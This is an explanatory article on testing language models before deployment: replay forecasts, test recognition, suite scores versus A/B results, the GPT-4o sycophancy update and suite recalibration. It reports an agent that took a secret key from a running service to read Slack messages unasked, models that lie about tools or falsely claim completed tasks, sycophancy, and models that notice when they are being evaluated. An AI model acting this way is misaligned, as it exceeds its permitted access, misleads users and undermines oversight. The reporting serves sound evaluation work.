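To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers gave a discriminator based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected by chance. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its fault rates were also close to those in the real sessions.

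GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the discriminator, so it may have missed flaws typical of its own writing. The original session is also less helpful when the candidate acts differently from the model in that session, which a much better model may often do.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later use of the method on 54,218 internal coding tasks. This time, the discriminator mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. The graders flagged serious misconduct by GPT-6 Astra on 34 tasks and by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 73. If the two models were equally well behaved, a gap this large would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

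### Whether models recognise a replay

A forecast can be wrong if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% for traditional evaluations, including SWE-bench. It recognised those evaluations by their exam-style questions and requests for a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from users who were trying the model out or wanted help with schoolwork.

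The researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before its replies for passages about how someone might grade or monitor the model. They found them in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones and between 0.8% and 76% of the traditional tests.

The shop's suite comes from real requests, so it may be harder for a model to recognise as a test than SWE-bench. But a tidied message, a customer called Jane Doe or an order numbered 12345 could still make a task look like a test. The shop can check by mixing its tasks with real conversations and asking a model to pick out the tests.

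Replayed coding tasks seem easier to recognise as tests than replayed chats. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced those sessions, so some of the difference may come from Astra itself. OpenAI considers the discriminator's 42.6% more informative, but Astra may recognise a simulated run even when the discriminator can't. More reassuringly, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. This comparison can't rule out that a model recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

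Replaying conversations from one company's model with another company's model gives the new model a further clue that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had six models judge whether real conversations looked like tests, and all six found those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. Even after a different model regenerated up to nine of the last messages, which model wrote the original conversation still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in the verdicts. OpenAI replays conversations that its own earlier models wrote, so this should affect it less than a shop that is moving to a new provider. To check for the effect, the shop could compare its results for later turns with those for customers' first messages, which have no earlier replies before them.

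### Forecasts from old public chats

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether WildChat could replace them. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the fault rates with those in live traffic.

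The forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For the three releases in the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent logs. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower fault rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Replaying WildChat exposed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at close to the live rate, although the chats are at least 18 months older than that model.

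Predictions from WildChat were much less accurate for six faults connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have completed a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. They also report an average error of a factor of 3.6 across all eight misconduct categories, which include these six. The two figures can't come from the same kind of average, so the errors were much larger for these faults, but how much larger is uncertain. This weakness isn't surprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled chats contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

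Companies that buy models usually can't read the models' full reasoning, so the researchers also graded the misconduct categories without it. The average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a judge that can't read the reasoning can hardly tell that a model hid its doubts.

### What the forecasts leave out

Each replay regenerates only one reply, so the candidate continues a conversation that the incumbent shaped. If the shop's incumbent checked the customer's identity in its second reply, replaying the third may not show that the candidate would have skipped the check. No customer answers the new reply, either. In a preliminary experiment on faults in ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues simulated further turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, but that result may not hold for an agent that needs six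 turns to complete a refund.

The main study also left out ChatGPT Enterprise, employees' conversations, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It excluded API traffic too, and a company like the shop would normally use these models through the API.

Replaying past conversations can't reliably reveal rare faults. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a million replays, so OpenAI still relies on people and software that deliberately try to provoke one. The search for unknown faults has been tested on only one example, calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before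 OpenAI released GPT-5.1, but it was a fairly common fault.

Finally, all 20 rates measure misbehaviour. A model could mislead users about its tools less often and still give worse advice. OpenAI suggests that the same method could forecast any property of a model in use, but this study didn't test whether it can forecast usefulness. That would be harder, because evidence of usefulness includes what users do after reading a reply, and no user sees a replayed one.

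### What a company with less traffic can copy

The shop can't measure faults as rare as OpenAI's. It would need about 390,000 replays, more than three years of its traffic, to tell apart two models with fault rates of 20 and 30 per 100,000 if the models never fail on the same conversation. About 3,900 replays are enough for rates of 2% and 3%. The shop should therefore forecast common events, such as handing the customer over to a person.

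The shop should first test the setup by replaying the current model's recent conversations with that same model. The candidate then replays the same conversations. Neither model should be able to reach the live refund system. If a model makes the same order lookup as in the original conversation, the harness can return the logged result, and a test copy of the database can handle all other calls. Before the shop finalizes its list of faults, two support workers should read a few hundred of the candidate's replies and look for unexpected problems.

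The results, per 1,000 replies, might look like this:

| Event | Incumbent, live | Incumbent, replayed | Candidate, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands the customer over to a person | 80 | 100 | 60 |
| Asks for details already given | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Promises a refund outside the policy | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The replay setup produces too many handovers, perhaps because the simulated order lookup fails too often. The shop should fix this if it can find the cause. If it can't, it can assume that the setup distorts both models' rates in the same proportion:

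forecast = incumbent's live rate × candidate's replayed rate / incumbent's replayed rate

= 80 × 60 / 100 = 48

OpenAI used similar reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol when it compared one replay with another instead of with live traffic. This reasoning fails if only one model triggers the fault in the setup, as happened with the newer model that seemed nine points better at data analysis.

Before the switch, the shop writes down its replay forecast of 48 customers handed over per 1,000 replies, the no-change forecast of 80, the grader prompts and the dates when it will measure the result. OpenAI measured GPT-5.4 in the second and third weeks after release, and the shop could do the same. If the new model hands over 55 customers per 1,000 replies, the replay forecast was off by a factor of 1.15 and the no-change forecast by 1.45. One success could be luck, but by recording forecasts for several switches,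 the shop could learn which events its replays can predict.

A company that isn't allowed to reuse customers' messages can still finalize its test before it sees any candidate. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for customer-service agents that generates simulated cases from the company's current written procedures and gives every candidate the same cases. The system then checks the resulting conversations for faults and, as a last step, compares the candidate online with the one already in use.

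## Do higher suite scores mean better results for users?

Suites and replays both run without live customers. To find out whether higher scores mean better results, a team has to compare those scores with what happens when real customers use the model.

### Outcomes to compare scores with

Companies already record several outcomes that can serve as a reference, and each can mislead:

| Outcome | How it can mislead |
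|---|---|
| The ticket closes as resolved | The customer may have given up |
| The user keeps the code | The code may contain a bug that nobody has noticed yet |
| The customer doesn't ask again | She may have phoned instead, or gone to another shop |
| The agent doesn't hand over to a person | It may have kept a case that needed one |
| The customer stays with the company | Prices and delivery times matter too, and the answer takes months |
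| The customer gives a good rating | Few people leave ratings, and the very pleased and very angry are more likely to |

If a customer stops replying after an AI agent asks for her order number a third time, many support systems will close her ticket after a few days, and the closed ticket will look like a success. Checking whether she writes again within a week catches some of these cases.

A company can also improve one outcome while making another worse. The digital bank Nubank tracks its self-service rate, which is the share of support cases that customers finish without a person, and a satisfaction score from a survey straight after the conversation. An agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing hard cases and frustrated customers to human staff, but this lowers the self-service rate (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*). The satisfaction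 score also comes from far fewer sessions, about 2,000 in one Nubank A/B test compared with about 27,800 for the self-service rate (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026, *Screen Before You Serve*).

Counts of what users accept have similar problems. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams, 2026) describes a model that suggests edits while a developer types. Showing more suggestions can raise the number that developers accept, but it also interrupts them more. Longer suggestions raise the number of characters that developers keep, even if the fraction they keep stays the same. Changes to the editor can also affect these counts without any change to the model. Dismissals fell by 22% when the editor stopped repeating suggestions that a developer had already ignored.

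### What an A/B test costs

An A/B test is the strongest check on a suite because chance decides which customers get the candidate. If the two groups' outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, the model is the likely cause. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

users. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% takes about 39,000 in each group. The shop handles 10,000 requests a month, so even if every request came from a different customer, the test would last nearly eight months. A rise from 50% to 53% takes about 4,400 in each group, or a little under a month.

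An A/B test needs more cases than a suite because each customer gets only one of the models, so their results can't be paired as they can when both models attempt the same task. If the two models' results differ on 20% of tasks, a suite could detect a one-point difference with about 15,700 tasks, a fifth of the 78,000 customers in the A/B test.

Customers may also get a worse agent while the test runs. Nubank limits this risk by initially sending 1% of traffic to each new version. For the shop, that would be 100 requests a month, enough to notice a severe failure but not a small decline. The test also has to run long enough to cover ordinary variation in use. Microsoft ran most of its experiments for at least a week to include both weekdays and weekends.

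An A/B test also captures changes in what people ask for, which a fixed set of tasks can't. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people may make different requests once they have a different model. If customers find that the candidate can handle complicated refunds, they may bring it more of them, and its live success rate could fall even though it does better on any given request. The suite and the A/B test would then rank the models differently, although both results would be correct.

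### Testing a suite against past launches

A company that has run several A/B tests can use them to test its suite. For each past change, the team lists how much the suite score moved and how much the live outcome moved. The shop's list might look like this:

| Change | Suite score | Live resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | +13 points | +5 points |
| B | +9 | +1 |
| C | +6 | +3 |
| D | +4 | −1 |
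| E | +2 | +1 |
| F | −3 | −2 |

The suite got the direction right for five of the six changes, all except D, but random guessing would do at least as well 11% of the time if rises and falls were equally common. If 80% of changes raised the suite score and 80% raised the live rate, the two would agree 68% of the time even if they were unrelated, and would agree on at least five of six changes 38% of the time.

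The sizes of the changes contain more information than their signs. Here the correlation between changes in suite score and changes in live resolution rate is 0.84, and each extra point on the suite went with about 0.4 points of live resolution. But with only six changes, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.98, so the suite could predict live results almost perfectly or barely at all. Few companies have enough A/B tests to narrow that range much.

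Noise makes the relationship harder to see. If the shop ran each A/B test for a month, with 5,000 customers in each group and a resolution rate near 50%, each live figure has a margin of about 2 points either side. The results for B, D and E are all smaller than that, so the one disagreement may be an accident of the A/B test. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives a formula for the effect of such noise:

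observed r² = true r² × reliability of the suite × reliability of the A/B tests

r² is the squared correlation. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variance in its results that comes from real differences between changes. In an example from Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, the suite's reliability is 0.8 and the A/B tests' is 0.5. A true r² of 0.6 then appears as 0.24, so a correlation of 0.77 looks like 0.49.

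A team can correct for measurement error by subtracting the known error variance from each measure's variance before calculating the correlation. This removed most of the bias in Schultzberg's simulations of 200 past changes. In one simulation with a true r² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

### The changes missing from the list

Most teams A/B-test only the candidates that did well on the suite, so they don't learn whether customers would have liked a low-scoring model. This also narrows the range of scores, which weakens the measured correlation between suite scores and A/B results. If the true correlation is 0.7 and a team tests only the better-scoring half of its candidates, it will see about 0.5.

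Listing only the models that were fully released causes a different bias. Those models usually did well in their A/B tests, so nearly every outcome on the list is positive, and a suite whose scores always rise will seem to predict them all. The list should include every change that reached an A/B test. If the risk to customers is small, the shop can also occasionally A/B test a candidate with a mediocre suite score.

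Combining different kinds of change can also mislead. Schultzberg simulated one group of changes resembling prompt edits, where the suite predicted the live outcome well (r² of 0.72), and another resembling model swaps, where it predicted almost nothing (0.02). Combining the groups gave an r² of 0.27, which understates the suite's accuracy for prompt edits and overstates it for model swaps. A rule fitted to both groups together and designed to keep harmful releases below 5% allowed 10.6% among the model swaps. A company that has validated its suite on five prompt edits therefore has little evidence about whether the suite can help it choose between models.

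Even a good suite can rarely replace an A/B test. Schultzberg works out a rule for a suite with a true r² of 0.6 and a team that accepts at most a 10% chance that a change released without an A/B test does no good. The team releases changes that gain at least 2.94 points on the suite, drops those that lose at least 3.02, and A/B tests the rest. With this rule, it can decide on only 20% of changes without an A/B test. It also gets no A/B evidence about those changes, so Schultzberg advises A/B testing a random share of them anyway.

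### Published comparisons

Microsoft's Copilot teams have published one of the fullest comparisons of offline scores with A/B results, covering five offline benchmarks and 20 A/B tests. They analyzed the tests in two groups because the baseline changed partway through. None of the correlations they show was significant after they corrected for the number of pairs they tested.

That doesn't show the benchmarks are useless. Most of the correlations rest on only eight to ten experiments. With ten experiments, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, even if a team tests only one correlation. The teams also stopped four other experiments early, mostly because the candidates were clearly doing badly, so some of the largest differences are missing.

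One benchmark replays recorded editing sessions and awards points for good suggestions. Models that scored higher on it tended to have more suggestions accepted (rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.05 in the two groups), but scores correlated much more strongly with dismissed suggestions (0.84 and 0.60), so the benchmark may partly have measured how readily a model makes suggestions. Another benchmark asks a judge to assess new suggestions in light of what the developer did with an earlier one. Models with a higher ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections tended to have fewer suggestions dismissed in both groups (−0.71 and −0.45), but the ratio had no consistent correlation with how much code developers kept.

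Gupta and colleagues report a "strong positive correlation" at Nubank between offline scores and customer satisfaction across successive versions of a card-delivery agent. They plot the versions but give no coefficient, and neither do the published accounts of Cursor's comparison with its online measures. Nubank's first version could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to a person, while later ones could track parcels and reissue cards. Those abilities would raise almost any offline score and also please customers, so the correlation is little help in choosing between two models with the same tools. The team had also used the suite to exclude weak versions before testing. One comparison did change the model, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 with an adapted prompt. GPT-5 scored higher on every offline check except conciseness, and it also did better with customers.

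In Nubank's later work, Alcobaça and colleagues had a language model play the customers and compared four versions' scores in simulation and in production. The correlation was 0.74, but with only four versions, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about a quarter of the time. The same judge graded both sets of conversations, so the correlation shows that the simulation resembled production, not that customers were happier.

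The team then used simulated conversations to choose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B as a replacement for GPT-5.2. Qwen failed more often on a simple average of the four checks (21% against 17%), so a team that looked only at the average might have rejected it. Almost all of the difference came from one check on retrieving information, which Qwen failed 35.2% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 2.4%. The engineers reduced those failures by revising the prompt. In the A/B test that followed, the self-service rate was 8.8 points higher with Qwen, and satisfaction didn't clearly change.

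Other companies' comparisons are less like choosing between language models. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between a judge's scores for proposed product strategies and the strategies' A/B test results. In *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026), better offline relevance scores were associated with more clicks and purchases, but less strongly for systems that select adverts based on users' past behaviour.

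### Code that passes its tests but wouldn't be accepted

Asking experts whether they would accept a model's output is cheaper than running an A/B test and closer to real use than an automated score. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests is good enough to use. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three of the benchmark's 12 projects without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

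Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores still averaged 24 points below the automated ones, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

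The gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers differed between models. This matters to a team choosing a model, because with a constant gap the better model would still score higher. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but the maintainers would have accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's patches. Most of its gain was working code that they thought was badly written. GPT-5's code was also substantially lower in quality than the Anthropic models' code.

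The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write cleaner code. They also had only one try each, whereas a human developer would revise a patch after the maintainer's comments. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. A company can check its own suite for such a gap by asking its engineers to review passing attempts from both models.

### Can a judge predict the A/B test?

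If a language model could predict the winner of an A/B test, a company could avoid much of the cost of running it. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) tried this on 330 real tests of web pages. A Gemini model looked at screenshots of the old and new versions and voted 16 to 20 times on which had won. Its votes agreed with the recorded winners with a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance. Nearly half of those winners came from tests with no significant difference. On the significant tests, kappa was 0.11, and the confidence interval included zero.

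The judge did better when it abstained unless one version got at least 80% of the votes. It then called about half the tests, and kappa on the significant ones rose to 0.31 (interval 0.03 to 0.56), though Dooskin had tried several thresholds. A follow-up on 109 other tests required a unanimous vote. The judge made 33 calls, with a kappa of −0.10. It was right on 76% of them, but always picking the new version would have been right on 94%. Dooskin considers 33 calls too few to settle the question.

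Fifteen specialists in web-page testing did no better than chance on 50 of the tests, although they agreed with one another fairly well (a kappa of 0.53). Dooskin suggests that people and models share beliefs about what makes a page work. In any suite whose graders assess what customers ought to like, the graders can likewise agree and still be wrong. However, the tests compared web pages, not language models, and Dooskin's company sells the judge. Predicting clicks from a screenshot may also be harder than predicting whether a customer will be satisfied with a correct refund.

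### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

The model generally did well in offline tests, including tests of its behaviour. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and their patterns of use. Some of the experienced staff who talked to the model thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy either. OpenAI weighed the good results against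 the staff's concerns and released the model.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating. If training teaches a model to win approval, a rise in approval is weak evidence that it has become more useful. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how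 people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a post about the episode, thought the biggest mistake was putting the results of automated tests and A/B tests ahead of staff concerns. OpenAI also says its decision was wrong, and has promised to block releases over such concerns even when A/B tests look good. It has added sycophancy to its release tests. But it doesn't report how often its staff had similar concerns about updates that turned out well. If they often do, blocking releases over those concerns would also stop good models.

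A more practical response to a tester's doubt is to find its cause and write a test for it. Microsoft's Copilot teams did this when people trying an early model noticed that it put correct code a line or more from where it belonged. Neither the offline benchmarks nor the A/B tests had caught the fault. The teams built a set of 19 cases from this and other faults testers had found, and ran later versions of the model on those cases before any larger test.

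The shop can check its online measures much as it checks a judge. Suppose that in an A/B test, 84% of the candidate's tickets are marked resolved, compared with 80% of the incumbent's. Support workers then read 500 resolved conversations from each model, which takes about 50 hours. They find that 95% of the incumbent's customers got what they needed, but only 85% of the candidate's, because the candidate more often ends conversations politely without fixing the problem. The true rates are 0.80 × 95% = 76% for the incumbent and 0.84 × 85% = 71% for the candidate, so the shop should keep the incumbent.

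## How is a suite recalibrated when usage and models change?

A suite that agreed with live results last year can stop agreeing for four reasons, and each needs a different repair:

| What changed | How the team can tell | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Users ask for different things | A new random sample of requests has a different mix from the suite | Reweight the tasks, or write new ones |
| Tasks have become too easy | Every recent model passes nearly all of them | Move them to the regression suite and write harder ones |
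| The grader has changed | Saved attempts get different verdicts | Regrade both models' attempts and collect new expert labels |
| The same score leads to a different outcome | Forecasts for several launches miss in the same direction | Refit the relation between score and outcome |

To narrow down the cause, the team can rerun the incumbent model on tasks that nobody has edited. If its score has changed by more than chance would explain, customer usage can't be the cause, so the team should check the grader, the harness and the provider. If only the live results have changed, the team should look at what customers are asking.

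### Reweighting for a new mix of requests

Suppose a software company built a suite for its coding assistant when half of all requests were small bug fixes. Its developers now hand over bigger jobs:

| Type of task | Share of suite | Share of traffic now | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bug fix | 50% | 30% | 80% | 72% |
| Question about the code | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Large new feature | 20% | 40% | 40% | 55% |

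On the old mix, A leads by a point:

A: 0.50 × 80 + 0.30 × 70 + 0.20 × 40 = 69

B: 0.50 × 72 + 0.30 × 70 + 0.20 × 55 = 68

On the new mix, B leads by 3.6 points:

A: 0.30 × 80 + 0.30 × 70 + 0.40 × 40 = 61

B: 0.30 × 72 + 0.30 × 70 + 0.40 × 55 = 64.6

The company can work this out from saved results without running either model again. If questions stay at 30% of traffic, B takes the lead once large features pass about 24%, so A's lead was always fragile. B's lead is also uncertain, because its standard error is about 3.4 points with 200 tasks if the models disagree on 20% of the tasks of each type.

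*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) both state two conditions that reweighting depends on: the old data must cover every group in the new population, and the cases within each group must have stayed the same. If "large new feature" used to mean one new screen and now means a whole app, doubling the weight of the old tasks won't reproduce the change. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* also cautions that a failed reweighting doesn't prove that the cases within groups have changed, since the weights themselves may be wrong.

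The traffic shares should come from a random sample of requests, not from user feedback, which can be badly skewed. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites one deployment where estimated quality was 34% based on feedback and 83% after correction. Some types of interaction were more than 28 times as likely as others to receive feedback.

### When the suite needs new tasks

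Each task's weight is its type's share of current traffic divided by its share of the suite. Here the weights are 0.6, 1 and 2. Uneven weights make a score less precise, and a standard formula from survey sampling shows by how much:

effective number of tasks = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 200 tasks, this gives 200² / 256 ≈ 156. The suite has lost about a fifth of its precision, which the company can probably accept.

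A more extreme shift would be harder to correct with weights. Suppose only 4 of the 200 tasks involve moving a project to a new programming language, and such requests grow from 2% of traffic to 30%. Each of those tasks gets a weight of 15, and the effective number of tasks falls to 40. One of them can now move the score by 7.5 points. The company should write new tasks when one task can move the score by more than the difference it cares about, when the effective number falls below what its comparisons need, or when a new type of request has no tasks to reweight.

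Some companies resample their traffic on a schedule. At the technology company T-Tech, more than 200 internal applications send requests to shared models, and many disappear before they have enough traffic for an A/B test. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* how the company draws its suite from about 100,000 queries a month, to match its production cycle. They check the suite against traffic with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two mixes are identical and grows as they become less alike. They measure it separately for task type, prompt length, application and requested model.

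Much of T-Tech's traffic consists of templates with a few words changed, so a random sample was full of near-duplicates, though it matched the traffic almost perfectly. The team now groups requests by template and gives each group places in proportion to the square root of its size. A template with 10,000 requests gets ten times as many places as one with 100, instead of a hundred times as many. This makes the suite much more varied, but the distance between its mix of applications and the traffic's rises from 0.001 to 0.281. Such a suite needs weights from its first day to estimate a production rate.

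### Tasks that have become too easy

A suite is saturated when models pass all the tasks they can reasonably solve, so a better model can't score higher. Anthropic warns that progress looks slow even before that point, because only the hardest tasks remain unsolved and a large gain in ability adds little to the score.

Anthropic's example is Qodo, whose one-shot tests missed Claude Opus 4.5's gains on longer tasks, so it replaced them with agentic ones. Anthropic doesn't give Qodo's scores, so the old tests may not have been strictly saturated. A new model could fail a third of a set of short questions, just as its predecessor did, and still be far better at tasks that take an hour. A team in Qodo's position needs longer tasks rather than harder short ones.

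In preparing Terminal-Bench 4.0, the maintainers called a task saturated if every model in the latest generation of every family solved it in all five attempts. Only two tasks met that standard. With ten models, the rule requires 50 successes in a row, so a task that meets it probably has an average failure rate below 6%.

Removing easy tasks makes the gap between two models' scores look wider without adding evidence. Suppose the shop's candidate passes 10 more tasks than the incumbent out of 200, a lead of 5 points. If the shop deletes 100 tasks that both models pass, the lead becomes 10 points, but the models' results still differ on the same tasks. The shop learns more only if it replaces the deleted tasks with ones on which the results might differ. It should keep the easy tasks in its regression suite and weight them by their share of real requests when it estimates the pass rate in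 production, because customers still send easy requests.

### A new version of the judge

If the team asks a provider for the "latest" version of a judge, the judge's grading can change overnight. The team should request a dated version, save the judge's prompt with the scores, and keep all attempts so it can regrade them.

Providers eventually withdraw old model versions, so the shop should have the old and new judges grade the same saved attempts while both are available. If the old judge passes 76% and the new one 71%, the 5-point drop comes from the judge. A judge's errors can differ between the models it grades, so the shop can't safely add 5 points to every future score. It should regrade both of the models being tested in full and have its experts label a new sample from each.

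A better grading method makes scores more trustworthy, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones until the team has regraded the old attempts. When T-Tech replaced a single side-by-side judge with different methods for different types of task, agreement with experts rose from a kappa of 0.62 to 0.85.

Expert labels also go out of date when the judge stays the same, because better models produce a larger share of good answers. The correction for sensitivity and specificity still works with old labels in that case, as Lee and colleagues explain, but prediction-powered inference doesn't. If a new model truly succeeds 90% of the time, the shop's judge passes 83%, and prediction-powered inference adds last year's 4-point gap to get only 87%. If the judge has changed, both methods need new labels.

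### Refitting the score to live outcomes

After each launch, the shop can add the result to its list of past changes and recalculate how suite scores relate to live outcomes. The six changes in its earlier list give this line:

forecast change in live resolution = −0.8 + 0.39 × change in suite score

A candidate that gains 8 points on the suite has a forecast rise of 2.3 points. But the 95% prediction interval, the range where a single new result should fall, runs from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 7.0.

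Suppose the shop launches that candidate and live resolution falls by 1 point. This result is inside the predicted interval, so the shop can't conclude from it that the relation has shifted. Including this seventh result lowers the slope from 0.39 to 0.34, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.73. The shop can therefore no longer rule out that suite gains have no connection with live gains. For the next candidate that gains 8 points on the suite, the predicted interval is wider still, from −3.7 to 7.0.

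Giving recent launches more weight helps the line follow a real change but effectively fits it to less data. If each launch counts 20% less than the one after it, the full list never provides more data than nine equally weighted launches would, however long it gets. A small company should probably treat the line as a rough guide and look for several prediction errors in the same direction before concluding that the relation has changed.

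It should also check whether someone has changed how the company measures the outcome. If the support system starts to close silent tickets after two days instead of seven, the resolution rate will rise even if the agent hasn't improved. Comparing the two groups within each A/B test helps guard against this, since the new rule applies to both.

Cursor has far more launches than the shop. It retrains its Composer model on user interactions in cycles of about five hours, checks each new version on CursorBench and other suites, and can release several in a day. Within a month it could collect more results than the shop will in a decade. But successive versions probably differ very little, so noise may hide the relation. The results would also be of little use for predicting the effect of a switch to another company's model.

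### Keeping scores comparable between versions

When a team replaces some of its tasks, old and new scores are no longer on the same scale. Suppose the shop swaps 80 of its 200 tasks for harder ones. The incumbent scored 80% on the old version, and the candidate scores 74% on the new one. The 120 tasks that stayed the same, called anchor tasks, give a fairer comparison:

| | Old version | New version | 120 anchor tasks |
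|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 80% | 69% when rerun | 82.5% |
| Candidate | not run | 74% | 86.7% |

The candidate is ahead by 4.2 points on the anchors, and by 5 points when the shop reruns the incumbent on the new version. Rerunning is better because it uses all 200 tasks and the current harness. Anchors are useful when the provider has withdrawn the old model, but with 120 anchors and 20% disagreement, the standard error is about 4 points. The shop can also keep the live outcomes from past launches, but it needs to score the models from those launches on the new version before it combines them with new launches.

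Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* gives a rule for how much to rerun after an edit. If the edit doesn't affect scores, such as a correction to the documentation, the maintainers reuse the old results. If only the grader changes, they regrade saved attempts. If the prompt, tools, data or resources change, they run the agents again. The version number records the kind of change, so a move from 3.0 to 4.0 means that old attempts need rerunning. The team applies the rule to each task separately, so editing one task doesn't require rerunning the whole suite.

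Anchors should cover the full range of difficulty. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied a data-analysis agent at Meta whose 519-question suite takes about three hours to run. They ranked the questions by difficulty using 287 earlier runs, divided them into equal bands and took the middle question from each. On 287 later runs, estimating the full score from 100 questions chosen this way gave an average error of 2.65 points, compared with 2.94 for random questions. With 200 questions, the errors were 1.40 and 1.79 points.

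Reusing old verdicts for questions whose results rarely changed was less accurate than running a random subset and ignoring the rest. The average error was 1.54 points with 69% of the questions run, compared with 0.93 for a random 67%. The team at Meta adopted the fixed subsets because they were simple to operate. The runs came from successive versions of one agent, and switching to a very different model could make old verdicts even less reliable.

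### CursorBench from 3.0 to 4.1

Cursor has revised its suite four times since version 3.0, which contained edits, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and bug fixes. Version 3.1 added code review, planning and questions about the codebase, and changed the grading of some edits. Version 3.2 added instruction following and advanced tool use. Version 4.0 added long tasks such as investigations and managing jobs, and 4.1 modified the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time.

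The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that Cursor updates the suite to follow changes in how developers work and to prevent saturation. Developers had begun to delegate long-running commands, data analysis and experiment monitoring. By version 3, the typical task involved more than twice as much code as in the original suite.

Scores fell as the suite changed:

| Model and setting | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
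|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 52.2 | | | |
| Composer 2.5 | | 63.2 | 56.1 | 27.7 | |
| Opus 4.8 High | | 58.4 | 58.0 | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol High | | | 63.5 | 35.7 | 33.2 |
| Opus 5 Low | | | 62.8 | 40.7 | |
| Sonnet 5.5 Extra High | | | | 53.1 | 49.9 |
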